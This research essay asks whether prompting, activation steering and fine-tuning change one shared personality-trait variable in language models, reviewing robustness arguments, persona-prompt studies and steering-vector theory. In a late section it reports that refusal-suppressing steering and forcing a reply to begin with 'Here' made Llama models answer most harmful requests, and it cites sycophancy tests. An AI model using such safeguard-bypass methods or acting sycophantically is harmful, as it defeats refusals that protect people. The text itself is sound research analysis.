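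|---|---|---|
| Prompt for agreeableness | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Prompt for extraversion | +0.10 | +0.45 |
| Steering for agreeableness | +0.35 | +0.30 |
| Steering for extraversion | +0.30 | +0.35 |
| Fine-tuning for agreeableness | +0.60 | +0.15 |
| Fine-tuning for extraversion | +0.20 | +0.55 |

In this example, prompting raises agreeableness by 0.40, steering by 0.35 and fine-tuning by 0.60. But the extraversion vector also raises agreeableness by 0.30, nearly as much as the agreeableness vector does. Only 0.05 of the steering effect is specific to the trait, compared with 0.30 for prompting and 0.40 for fine-tuning. Both vectors may be making the model more enthusiastic. Researchers who studied only agreeableness would see the three gains and conclude that the methods agree.

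Effects on other traits can be real rather than errors. For example, a model that becomes more agreeable might also become more talkative. If so, prompting, steering and fine-tuning for agreeableness should all raise extraversion by a similar proportion. This would be good evidence that the methods change the same variable, because nobody tuned them to produce that side effect. Campbell and Fiske recommend including traits that researchers expect to be unrelated, which makes the results easier to interpret. They also warn that a test can only distinguish a trait from the other traits in the matrix. For instance, a test might distinguish agreeableness from extraversion but not from flattery.

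A more basic limit of a matrix of trait scores is that every column comes from the model's text, so two separate mechanisms with similar effects on that text would pass the test. Researchers can add a column for a candidate internal variable, measured before the answer begins, and check whether all three agreeableness interventions change it while the extraversion interventions don't. That would test whether the methods change the same quantity, but not whether that quantity produces the trait.

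### The dispute over robustness

Philosophers of science call a result robust if it holds up under several different methods. They disagree about how much this proves.

Wimsatt treats robustness, or agreement between independent methods, as a criterion of what is real. We trust that a table is there because we see and feel its edges in the same place, and few illusions could fool both senses in the same way. Wimsatt's method has four steps: use a variety of independent procedures, look for what stays the same, find out how far the sameness extends, and explain where it breaks down. The last two matter for traits, because a researcher who stops after showing that prompting, steering and fine-tuning all raise a trait's score has completed only the first two. Wimsatt also warns of "illusory robustness", which arises when researchers wrongly assume that their methods are independent.

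Stegenga thinks such mistakes are hard to avoid, since scientists often can't tell whether their methods are independent, or in what respect they should be. The bigger problem, in Stegenga's view, is that evidence from different methods usually conflicts. For example, clinicians who had watched influenza outbreaks thought the virus spread by close contact, but mathematical models and some experiments suggested it could travel through the air. More kinds of evidence only deepened the disagreement, and scientists had no agreed way to combine them.

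Applying Bayes' rule to mixed results requires numbers that researchers don't have, such as how often steering succeeds when the variable exists. Suppose that, in the earlier example, prompting and fine-tuning succeed but steering fails. If steering succeeds 90% of the time when the variable exists, its failure has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The three results together then lower the probability that the variable exists from 0.3 to 0.22, so the one failure outweighs the two successes. But steering might fail for another reason, such as a badly chosen layer. If it succeeds only 60% of the time even when the variable exists, the same three results raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.53.

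Campbell and Fiske were less discouraged by conflict between methods. They advise considering whether both methods are poor, whether one measures something else, or whether the trait isn't a single thing. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, likewise replies to Stegenga that robustness is still useful as an aim of inquiry. Both responses are reasonable, but they help decide what to investigate next, not how confident to be in the meantime.

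Schupbach, in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, rejects the focus on independence altogether. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water and wondered whether the shape of that species' pollen was responsible. Pollen of other shapes jiggled too. Powdered minerals also moved, which ruled out something alive in the grains as the cause. These experiments used almost the same setup, including the water and the way the particles were suspended in it, so they could easily have shared an error. They were still informative because each one ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had not. On Schupbach's account, a new method adds support if the favoured hypothesis predicts that the result will appear again and a rival predicts that it won't.

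When studying traits, finding a test that separates two explanations is more practical than trying to prove that two methods are independent. For example, after several successes we might give a probability of 0.44 to a shared variable, 0.30 to a stock phrase that the judge rewards, and 0.26 to separate routes inside the model. A fourth method with the same judge would do little to separate the first two explanations. Instead, we could delete the phrase from all answers and score them again. We expect the gain to survive with probability 0.95 if there is a shared variable or separate routes, but only 0.05 if the phrase was responsible. If the gain survives, the probability of the phrase explanation drops to 0.02 and that of a shared variable rises to 0.61.

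The probability of separate routes also rises, from 0.26 to 0.36, because ruling out one explanation makes all the remaining ones more likely. Ruling out answer length, general positivity and role-play would further raise the probabilities of both separate routes and a shared variable. Distinguishing between these two explanations requires an intervention inside the model, such as blocking the candidate variable while the prompt is in place.

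Researchers can sometimes control for a rival explanation statistically. When model size dominated the factor behind benchmark scores, Kearns built a statistical model in which size was an explicit input to capabilities, and the dominant factor disappeared. Researchers studying traits could control for answer length in the same way.

Stegenga and Menon prove that results that are independent in their strict sense always support a hypothesis more together than separately. But they see "a wide gulf" between raising a hypothesis's probability and justifying belief that the thing it describes is real. In the worked example, there is still a 29% chance that no shared variable exists after three independent successes.

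### Choosing methods with different biases

Epidemiologists have turned these ideas into working rules because they often can't run the experiments they want. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, define triangulation as combining several approaches whose main sources of bias are different and, as far as anyone can tell, unrelated. The approaches must address the same causal question, and researchers should state each one's main biases and, where possible, their direction. Ideally, some of the biases point in opposite directions. If a method that tends to exaggerate an effect and one that tends to hide it both find the effect, bias is a poor explanation for their agreement.

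A prompt that names agreeableness might exaggerate the effect by inviting the model to act out the trait. A steering vector strong enough to damage the writing might hide the effect if the judge marks clumsy answers down. If both methods raised the score, neither bias could explain both results. But if both methods also added compliments, the compliments could explain both increases.

Lawlor and colleagues don't count several statistical analyses of the same dataset as triangulation, since they all share the data's flaws. Studies that look very different can also share a bias. For example, statins lower LDL cholesterol, and some genetic variants lower it by mimicking what statins do. If statins also affect the heart in some other way, those variants probably do too, so a clinical trial of statins and a study of people with the variants would be biased in the same way. Steering and prompting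 might also share a bias, because steering vectors are usually built from prompted answers.

*A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* adds that researchers should mostly choose their approaches before they have results, so that the approaches complement one another. If they also fix the settings in advance, this limits how much they can select approaches for having succeeded.

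Methods can agree about a cause while disagreeing about the size of its effect. In an example discussed by Lawlor and colleagues, three kinds of study all found that lower blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease, but genetic studies found the largest effect, studies that followed groups of people found a smaller one, and drug trials found the smallest. Length of exposure could explain the difference, because people carry their genes for life, whereas the studies that followed groups covered about 13 years and the trials under 5. The likely biases couldn't explain it, because they would have exaggerated the effect in the two kinds of study where it was smaller.

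On Gemma-2-2B, LoRA may also have raised agreeableness more than steering did (0.97 versus 0.44) because it made the same change more strongly. To check, researchers could weaken the fine-tuning until both methods raise agreeableness equally. The equal scores would not count as evidence, because the researchers would have tuned the methods to produce them, but any differences in the effects on other traits would be much harder to explain by strength.

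## What a prompt changes besides the trait

Suppose a researcher adds "You are warm, cooperative and trusting" to a system prompt, and the model's agreeableness score rises. That instruction describes a trait, but it also makes the prompt longer, gives the model words to repeat, and reveals which answers the researcher wants. Any of these other changes could have raised the score.

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call a prompt edit a compound treatment because it changes the wording along with the thing the researcher means to change. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It changed 14.1% of its answers when they reworded a single sentence and left the gender alone, so the first figure by itself doesn't show gender bias. They then rechecked an earlier study that had found models sensitive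 to gender and writing style in treatment decisions. Only 5 of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than harmless rewording did, and about 6 would be expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The same comparison can detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

### Role performance and compliance

Developers train chat models to do what users ask, so a model asked to be agreeable may produce agreeable text simply because it is following the instruction. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that models tended to adopt a policy, such as avoiding losses in a card game, even when the prompt only asked them to evaluate it. A questionnaire about agreeableness could therefore act as a mild instruction to be agreeable.

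A prompt that describes a character may also lead the model to fill in other details of that character. Gui and Toubia (2023) found a similar effect in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, where they asked GPT-4o mini to act as a shopper and varied the price of 40 grocery products. Raising the price also raised the model's estimates of what the shopper had paid last time and what a competing product cost. The simulated shoppers bought most at middling prices, whereas real people bought less as prices rose. The model had apparently inferred other details of the situation from the price. Similarly, "agreeable" might suggest a speaker who is younger, less expert or employed in customer service, and each of these could change the answers.

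Specifying the missing details only partly helps, because they then influence the model's answers more than they would a real shopper's. Gui and Toubia got better results by describing the experimental design to the model. That would probably backfire for traits, since telling the model that the researcher is comparing levels of agreeableness gives it even more information about which answer to perform.

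### Trait words, length and register

Model outputs often repeat phrases from the prompt, as *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (2022) warns. If the prompt says "cooperative" and the answer begins "I'm always happy to cooperate", a judge model may base its score on that phrase and ignore the advice that follows. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025) tries to prevent this by telling the model not to mention its personality traits. Its classifier must also list the clues it used and state whether they were explicit or implicit. The instruction removes the most obvious repetition, but the model can still use synonyms for the trait.

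However, judges don't simply invent the trait. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* (2026), four people read 100 answers a model had written under trait prompts. They knew which two opposite traits were in question, but not which one the prompt had asked for or how the judge had scored the answer. They saw a clear trait in 79% of the answers, though not necessarily the requested one. Prompts evidently change text in ways people notice, but some of what they notice could be words echoed from the prompt.

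A prompt that asks a model to be agreeable may also make its answers longer, more informal or more focused on feelings, and how much this distorts the score depends on the trait. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), judge models' ratings of verbosity correlated at 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. The judges' ratings of responsiveness, meaning how well a model adapts to and engages with the user, were barely related to length or formatting.

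### Small changes of wording

Lin cites accuracy differences of up to 76 percentage points from trivial changes to a prompt, such as extra spaces, different punctuation or a new order of examples. One agreeableness prompt may therefore have an effect that another prompt with the same meaning doesn't.

A prompt's wording also affects the directions researchers find inside a model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model registers that it is being tested. Noël wrote six ways of announcing a test and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside each. Two directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of about 0.37. Researchers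 build steering vectors in the same way, so these can also depend on the wording of the prompts.

The choice of wording could reverse a conclusion. Across the same four models, the correlation between model size and apparent awareness of being tested was +0.94 with one pair of wordings and −0.82 with another. Noël deliberately made the wordings diverse, which could exaggerate the problem, but the opposite results of two published studies both fell within that range.

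More test questions would hardly make the scores more reliable. Noël calculated a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if the scores reflect only real differences between models and 0 if they reflect none. It was 0.018 with one pair of wordings. Unlimited questions would raise it to just 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.54. A trait study that asks a thousand questions under one prompt therefore gives precise information about that prompt but very little about prompting in general.

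### Instructions and examples

Researchers can prompt for a trait by describing it or by showing examples of it. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) tested whether these two kinds of prompt work the same way inside a model. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, giving a word's opposite or translating a word into Spanish. A prompt could contain ten solved examples, such as "Japan" followed by "Tokyo", or an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city".

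The study relies on function vectors, which make a model perform a task when researchers add them to the residual stream. They come from attention heads, the parts of each layer that bring in information from earlier token positions. For examples, the procedure is:

1. Collect prompts that the model answers correctly, and average each head's output at the last token.
2. Make uninformative versions of the prompts by shuffling the answers, so that Japan might go with Santiago.
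3. Run the model on an uninformative prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much this helps: effect of head = P(correct answer | head replaced) − P(correct answer | head unchanged).
4. Take the 20 heads with the largest effects across tasks. The sum of their average outputs for one task is its function vector.

Because an instruction has no answers to shuffle, Davidson and colleagues replaced it with unrelated text of about the same length and probability. They used random tokens, passages from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks. With no instruction or examples in the prompt, the resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

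Instructions and examples mostly relied on different attention heads. Of the top 20 heads for each, they shared 7 in the Llama models with 3 billion weights and 4 in those with 8 billion. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one on average, so the overlap is small but above chance. Combining the instruction heads with activations from examples usually worked better than the reverse, which suggests that following instructions uses heads with a minor role in learning from examples. Instruction vectors were also much more effective in models that had gone through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, whereas example vectors worked well without it.

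Adding both vectors usually improved accuracy more than adding either one, which suggests that they carry different information. This evidence is weaker because adding the same vector twice sometimes worked about as well. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of prompt don't produce a common task representation, at least not one detectable with function vectors, but they acknowledge that they can't prove none exists. Different heads could still write the same quantity into the residual stream, and the outputs of heads shared by both kinds of prompt were more alike in later layers. Traits might also behave differently from tasks with one-word answers.

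Treating "prompting" as one method is risky. The prompt that raised agreeableness by 0.50 on Gemma-2-2B contained both examples and an instruction, so the result doesn't show which of them caused the increase, or whether they changed the same thing. Agreement between an instruction and a set of examples is better evidence of a shared variable than agreement between two wordings of an instruction. The evidence is still limited, because both kinds of prompt can supply trait words and reveal what the researcher wants.

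### What models say about themselves and what they do

If a prompt works mainly through compliance, its effect should be largest when the test resembles the request. A model told "You are cooperative" can easily agree with "I am cooperative", but the prompt is less clear about how to handle a refund dispute. Many studies measure traits with questionnaires, so it matters whether the answers predict behaviour.

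Contreras tested this on 25 models from 17 developers. Earlier studies had mostly used human personality questionnaires, which might simply not suit language models. Contreras therefore wrote 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The answers formed five stable traits. The models then answered 20 everyday requests five times each, which produced 2,500 answers. Three judge models rated the answers, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. These are the correlations across models:

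| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Judge and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and judge models broadly agreed about how the models behaved, but the models' self-reports were almost unrelated to that behavior. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55, so noise in them can't explain this. For guardedness, which people rated most reliably, the correlation with self-reports was slightly negative. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated more strongly with the judge models' ratings (0.53) than with people's (0.18), so agreement between a questionnaire and a judge model can be misleading.

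Contreras compared models and didn't vary a trait prompt, so these results show only that self-report and behaviour can differ. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) showed that a prompt can change self-report without a matching change in behaviour. They gave 12 models an agreeable persona, using three styles of prompt, and tested how well the models' scores predicted whether the persona was present. To measure sycophancy, they asked each model about a moral dilemma, asked again after a user had stated the opposite opinion, and recorded whether the model switched. A one-standard-deviation increase in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the persona was present by at least 36, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by at most 1.4.

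The agreeableness test may have measured the wrong behaviour, since agreeable people don't necessarily abandon their moral judgments. But a persona with high self-control similarly changed what models said about their self-control without reliably changing how many risks they took in a card game.

Kocielnik and colleagues followed this up by asking 11 models more specific questions about what they intended to do in the task itself. Stated intentions correlated with sycophancy at 0.47 when the questions and the task were in one conversation, but at −0.07 when they were in separate conversations. The models described themselves similarly in both cases but behaved differently, apparently because their earlier answers were no longer there to act as a prompt. The correlation for honesty fell less, from 0.67 to 0.53. Giving the models personas made their self-reports more consistent in most cases,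 but the correlation for sycophancy rose only to 0.09.

If a prompt and a steering vector both raise a questionnaire score, the only effect they share may be a change in how the model describes itself.

### In defence of prompting

Prompting has the advantage that the model reaches every resulting state by its ordinary computation, which may not be true of steering or fine-tuning. Adding a vector can produce activations that no text would produce, and fine-tuning changes the computation itself. If a candidate variable rises under a prompt, the original model could already set it.

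The objection about role performance is also weaker because people ask models to play roles every day, so even a variable that the model uses only for roles would be part of normal use. But some prompts are unusual, such as those that begin with 128 examples of a persona's opinions. The argument from normal use works best for prompts that bring the trait out without requesting it, such as a message from someone who has just lost a relative.

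### Controls that help

The simplest control is a neutral prompt of equal length. Yang and colleagues used a fixed, irrelevant sentence, and also paraphrases that changed about the same share of tokens as the edit they were testing. Irrelevant text controls for length, but not for the effect of receiving any instruction. An equally long request for something else, such as a well-organised answer, controls for both. Suppose the agreeable prompt raises the score by 0.40, irrelevant text by 0.05, and the request for a well-organised answer by 0.15. Then only 0.25 of the increase is specific to the agreeable prompt.

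Researchers can also keep the answer text identical. They write an answer *a* that concedes a point and an equally long answer *d* that doesn't, and compute how strongly the model prefers *a* under each prompt *p*:

preference(p) = log P(a | p) − log P(d | p)

Because the answers are fixed, a higher preference under the agreeable prompt than under the neutral one can't come from longer answers or a change of subject. Neither answer should contain words from the prompt. The same method lets researchers compare activations over identical words.

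Neither control rules out compliance, because the prompt still contains the researcher's request. The best available check for compliance is a behavioural test that never names the trait. For example, a customer might insist on a refund that company policy forbids, and the researcher would record whether the model gives way. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend running the questionnaire and the behavioural test in separate conversations, so that the model's descriptions of itself can't influence its behaviour.

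## What activation steering changes besides the trait

A steered model isn't asked to be agreeable, so it can't be complying with a request. Steering therefore avoids the most serious objection to prompting, but it also changes things other than the trait. If the agreeable answers used to compute the steering vector were longer and had more exclamation marks, the vector may also make the model's answers longer and add exclamation marks. The vector is applied at the same strength whether the model is settling a complaint or copying out a phone number, and at high strength it makes the text incoherent.

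Matched controls can detect many of these side effects, but two proofs from 2026 raise harder problems. According to one, steering puts the model into states that no prompt produces. According to the other, many different vectors have the same effect, so a vector that works may not be the direction the model uses to represent the trait.

### States that no prompt produces

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any prompt could give a model the same activations as steering does. They prove that, with probability 1, no prompt can. "Non-surjective" in the title means that some vectors the residual stream could hold are not produced by any prompt.

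Steering an activation vector will almost certainly turn it into one that no prompt could produce. A prompt is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so someone could in principle list all prompts one by one. At a given layer, each prompt produces one vector per token position, so the vectors that prompts produce could be listed too. But a vector of real numbers has uncountably many possible values, so prompts can produce almost none of them.

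Counting alone isn't a proof, because steering vectors aren't random. Researchers compute them from the model's own activations, and such vectors might always lead from one dot to another. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues use the fact that a transformer's activations are a real-analytic function of its weights, provided that its layers use smooth functions. A real-analytic function equals its Taylor series around every point. If it isn't zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set so thin that a random draw almost never lands in it. For a steered prompt and a rival prompt without steering, they define

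g(Θ) = ‖r′(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

where Θ stands for the model's weights, r′ is the activation for the rival prompt, r is the activation for the steered prompt before the researcher adds the vector at that position, and v is the steering vector. The two states match exactly when g is zero. The proof then runs as follows:

1. The steering vector is a difference between averages of activations, so it is also a real-analytic function of the weights. So is g.
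2. There is at least one setting of the weights for which g isn't zero. Mishra and colleagues construct one for each way in which two prompts can differ. In the simplest case, they set all weights to zero except those that encode a token's position.
3. Therefore g is zero only for a vanishingly thin set of weights, and a model with random initial weights almost never has them.
4. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability of a match is still zero for all of them together.

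Earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues extends this kind of result from random initial weights to trained ones. Someone could still deliberately choose a vector that makes the steered state match a prompt's state at one token, but the two states would almost surely differ at the next token.

The proof assumes that no position has the same token in all the high-trait texts. This isn't true for chat models, whose conversations usually begin with the same marker. But the proof needs only one suitable setting of the weights for each case, so a different construction could probably avoid the assumption.

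### How much an exact mismatch proves

We can learn little about traits from the theorem alone. Nikolaou and colleagues used the same reasoning to show that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations. "Be agreeable" and "Be very agreeable" therefore produce different activations too, but that doesn't mean they work by different mechanisms. The theorem also holds for a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which wouldn't change the answer at all.

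The theorem also doesn't cover the limited precision with which real models store activations. A vector of 2,048 numbers with 16 bits each has 2³²⁷⁶⁸ possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the number of possible 2,000-token prompts is larger than that, so counting no longer guarantees that there are vectors no prompt can produce at a given position.

It is more useful to ask how far steered activations are from those of the nearest prompt. Mishra and colleagues leave the theory of near-matches to future work, but they measured these distances in three small chat models with up to about a billion weights. They steered the models with a vector that suppresses refusals and, separately, with an "evil" vector, using ten questions for each.

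Mishra and colleagues looked for a matching prompt with an algorithm called SipIt. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. SipIt recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they mostly got the original question back, and the model answered it as if it had not been steered.

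This shows that steering doesn't turn a question into a different question of the same length. SipIt can't add a sentence in front of the question, so the test doesn't show whether adding a system prompt such as "You are evil" would bring the activations closer to the steered ones.

In a second experiment with longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 harmful questions, with answers from a steered model, before the test question. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B often stopped refusing, much as it did under steering. But as the number of examples grew, activations over the test question and its answer moved further from the steered ones. They should have moved closer if the examples worked in the same way as the vector. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce a similar effect by different means.

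That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports, because the distance between whole activation vectors is a poor measure of whether one variable has the same value in both. In the earlier example with three-number activations, agreeableness was the second number, z. Suppose a neutral prompt gives (2, 1, 1) and steering changes this to (2, 5, 1). A prompt with many agreeable examples gives (6, 5, 4), since the examples also affect topic and style. The steered state is 4 units from the neutral state and 5 units from the prompted one, so adding the examples moved the prompt's state farther from the steered state. But z is 5 under both steering and prompting, and the two methods may produce agreeableness in exactly the same way.

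The comparison also lacked a matched control. The baseline was a prompt with no examples, but any long prefix would change the activations somewhat. A control prompt with 64 harmless questions and ordinary answers would have shown how much of the extra distance was related to refusal.

A comparison of behaviour gives better evidence that steering can do things that text can't. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 4% of 572 harmful requests. It answered 93% when Mishra and colleagues forced its answer to begin with "Here", and 99% with steering. They also tested a version that developers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations. It answered none of the requests, even when its answer had to begin with "Here", but steering still raised the figure to 91%. However, "Here" is only one of many possible text attacks, and the scoring counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success,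 so some answers may have been useless.

When researchers steer a trait, a large push may change behaviour through a mechanism that the model doesn't otherwise use. They can reduce this risk by first measuring the candidate variable across many ordinary conversations, then steering within its usual range. If the variable normally lies between 1 and 6, steering it to 5 is a more natural test than steering it to 20. This rules out effects that come from pushing the variable to extreme values, though the model's overall internal state may still be abnormal.

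### Many vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's outputs can't reveal which steering vector is the right one. A quantity is identifiable if no other value of it would produce the same observations. They consider small pushes, for which the change in output is nearly proportional to the push:

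o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

As before, h is the residual stream and α the steering strength. The output o is the list of raw scores that the model converts into probabilities for the next token. J, the Jacobian, is a matrix that records how much each score changes when each number in h changes slightly. Now suppose that there is a vector v₀ to which the output doesn't respond, so that Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

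so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, to a first approximation. Any multiple of v₀ would do as well, which gives infinitely many equivalent steering vectors.

For example, a model might have three activation numbers and two possible next tokens. The first token's score rises by 2 for each unit of the second number, the second token's score rises by 1 for each unit of the first number, and neither score depends on the third number. Steering with (0, 4, 0) raises the first token's score by 8 and doesn't change the second's. Steering with (0, 4, 7) has the same effect on both scores, although the cosine similarity between the two vectors is only about 0.5.

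The algebra is correct, but it applies only if real models have such a v₀. J has a row for each token in the vocabulary, often 50,000 or more, and a column for each of the roughly 4,000 activation numbers. A matrix of that shape need not have any direction with no effect. J also changes from one conversation to the next, so v₀ would have to be ineffective in all of them. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the size of J's null space, the set of directions with no effect, from how activations vary across prompts, rather than measuring the null space itself. But a direction along which activations rarely vary may still have a large effect when steering pushes along it. A weaker version of the claim is plausible, since some directions probably affect the output very little.

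They then tested the idea on five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For each trait they built a vector v in the usual way, from 50 pairs of prompts. They compared steering with v to steering with v plus a random vector at right angles to it, using classifiers to score the answers to 100 new prompts. They measured the effect with Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. By convention, researchers call values below 0.2 negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, the mean d was 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. Agreeableness had the largest value on both models, at 0.186 for Llama and 0.156 for Qwen.

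These numbers are much weaker evidence than they appear, because v plus a random vector still contains all of v. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction. If agreeableness depended on exactly one direction, adding a random vector would hardly change it, and the sum would work about as well as v alone. The experiment therefore can't distinguish a trait controlled by one direction from a trait controlled by many.

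Vectors at right angles to v were not in the null space. In a test on formality, politeness and humour, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared the models' raw output scores. Adding a vector at right angles to v changed these scores 0.49 to 0.90 times as much as replacing v with a random vector of the same length did. A vector in the null space (Jv₀ = 0) would barely have changed them. However, the models' predicted next token stayed the same in 81% to 96% of cases.

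It is also unclear how much v itself changed the scores. Suppose a model scores 0.70 for agreeableness under v and 0.71 under v plus a random vector. If it also scores 0.70 without steering, the two vectors are equivalent only because neither works. Venkatesh and Kurapath's tables compare steered answers with other steered answers and don't give the gain over no steering. They varied the steering strength from 0 to 3, but from this they again conclude that the two vectors give similar scores.

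The same gap affects their most striking result. For each trait, they built a second vector using principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the activations vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in broadly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but their effects differed by a d of only 0.19. Both vectors could have raised the same variable equally while changing other parts of the activations in opposite ways. A simpler explanation is that neither vector changed sentiment much.

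*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) gives better evidence for non-identifiability. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's personality and its behaviour as an assistant. Vectors built from seven types of prompt pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. They also tended to succeed on the same behaviours and fail on the same ones, which would be hard to explain if none of them had any effect.

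Braun found that steering was more reliable when the activation differences between paired answers pointed in similar directions across pairs, and when the vector clearly separated high-trait from low-trait activations. When these conditions don't hold, the model may represent the behaviour in a way that no single direction captures, so a failed steering vector is weak evidence that the model has no variable for the trait.

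Even if many steering vectors work equally well, they could all be changing the same variable. If that variable is z = w · h, many vectors raise it by the same amount, so we should expect to find many equivalent vectors. Researchers could still find w by adding small pushes in many directions and recording how much each one changes the trait. In the three-number example, three pushes would be enough. Because of non-identifiability, a vector that works isn't necessarily the model's agreeableness direction, but the model could still have one.

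### Steering vectors and the circle of human values

Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that researchers need constraints beyond the behaviour a vector produces. One possible constraint is how vectors for different traits relate to one another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle, with compatible values such as achievement and power close together and conflicting ones such as self-direction and conformity on opposite sides. If steering vectors capture the values themselves, the vectors for neighbouring values should point in similar directions.

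*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 values and seven steering methods. Four of the methods, including the usual difference of means, extract a vector from the model's activations on contrasting answers. The other three optimise a vector to make the model favour the desired answer.

With 20 values on the circle, neighbours are 18° apart, so the theory predicts that two values k steps apart have a similarity of cos(18° × k). That is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Abootorabi and colleagues subtracted the average of the 20 vectors from each one, calculated the cosine similarity of all 190 pairs, and correlated the ranking with the prediction. The results for Qwen3.5-9B-Base were:

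| Method | Type | Gain in desired answers (percentage points) | Correlation with the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | extracted | 11.7 | 0.46 |
| Sparse features (SAS) | extracted | 10.0 | 0.51 |
| Gradual path (ODESteer) | extracted | 9.7 | 0.27 |
| Rotation (SphericalSteer) | extracted | 9.4 | 0.40 |
| Gradient descent (OPT) | optimised | 9.6 | 0.11 |
| Preference pairs (BiPO) | optimised | 8.9 | 0.12 |
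| Simulated training step (COLD-Steer) | optimised | 5.5 | 0.03 |

The gains are relative to the unsteered model, so all seven methods had some effect. OPT worked nearly as well as SAS, but its vectors correlated only weakly with the circle, less than the model's raw activations did before any steering (0.22). The gains are less even on Llama-3.1-8B, where three of the extracted methods gained about 18 to 20 points and the optimised ones only 6 to 7.5. But ODESteer, which gained 6.6 points, still had a correlation of 0.31 with the circle, while none of the optimised methods exceeded 0.11.

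Extracted and optimised vectors differ in how steering towards one value affects the others. Abootorabi and colleagues steered towards each value and measured how the model's answers changed on the other 19. They then subtracted the average strength of each vector and the average ease of shifting each value. With extracted vectors, the remaining effect tended to shrink with distance around the circle, and the correlation between closeness and effect was 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. With optimised vectors, the correlation was 0.08 to 0.20 on Qwen and negative on Llama. Each correlation is based on only ten averages, one per distance, so the individual correlations are rough, but the ranges don't overlap on either model. The null-space argument can't explain this difference in behaviour. Each optimised vector might contain a large arbitrary part that does nothing, which would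 hide any similarity between vectors but wouldn't change the model's answers.

Two vectors that succeed equally on their target can therefore differ in discriminant validity, because they have different effects on other values.

Abootorabi and colleagues ran three checks on their dataset. When they rebuilt the difference-of-means vectors for Qwen from entirely new examples, the correlation with the circle was 0.44 instead of 0.46. When another model paraphrased every question and answer, it was 0.46. Particular examples or wordings are therefore unlikely to explain the correlation. Many examples were labelled with several values, so the vectors for achievement and power, for example, could be similar just because they shared arguments. The third check therefore used a sample in which about half of the examples had a single label, and the correlation fell to 0.32. The correlation for raw activations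 also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the change of sample may explain some of the drop. The correlations for the optimised methods stayed below 0.1 in all three checks on both models.

None of these checks rules out shared topics as an explanation. Paraphrasing an argument preserves its topic, and arguments for neighbouring values may tend to share topics. The vectors would then reflect similarities between people's arguments rather than any variable the model uses to choose an answer. Researchers could test this by writing arguments about the same question for all 20 values.

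The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The p-values, some below one in a trillion, were calculated as if the 190 pairs were independent, but the pairs come from only 20 vectors, each of which appears in 19 pairs. Shuffling the 20 labels around the circle many times would give a fairer test. A correlation of 0.51 also leaves about three-quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. Resemblance to the circle isn't clearly better than steering strength at predicting effects on other values. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, resemblance had a correlation of 0.84 with those effects, and steering strength had a correlation of 0.78.

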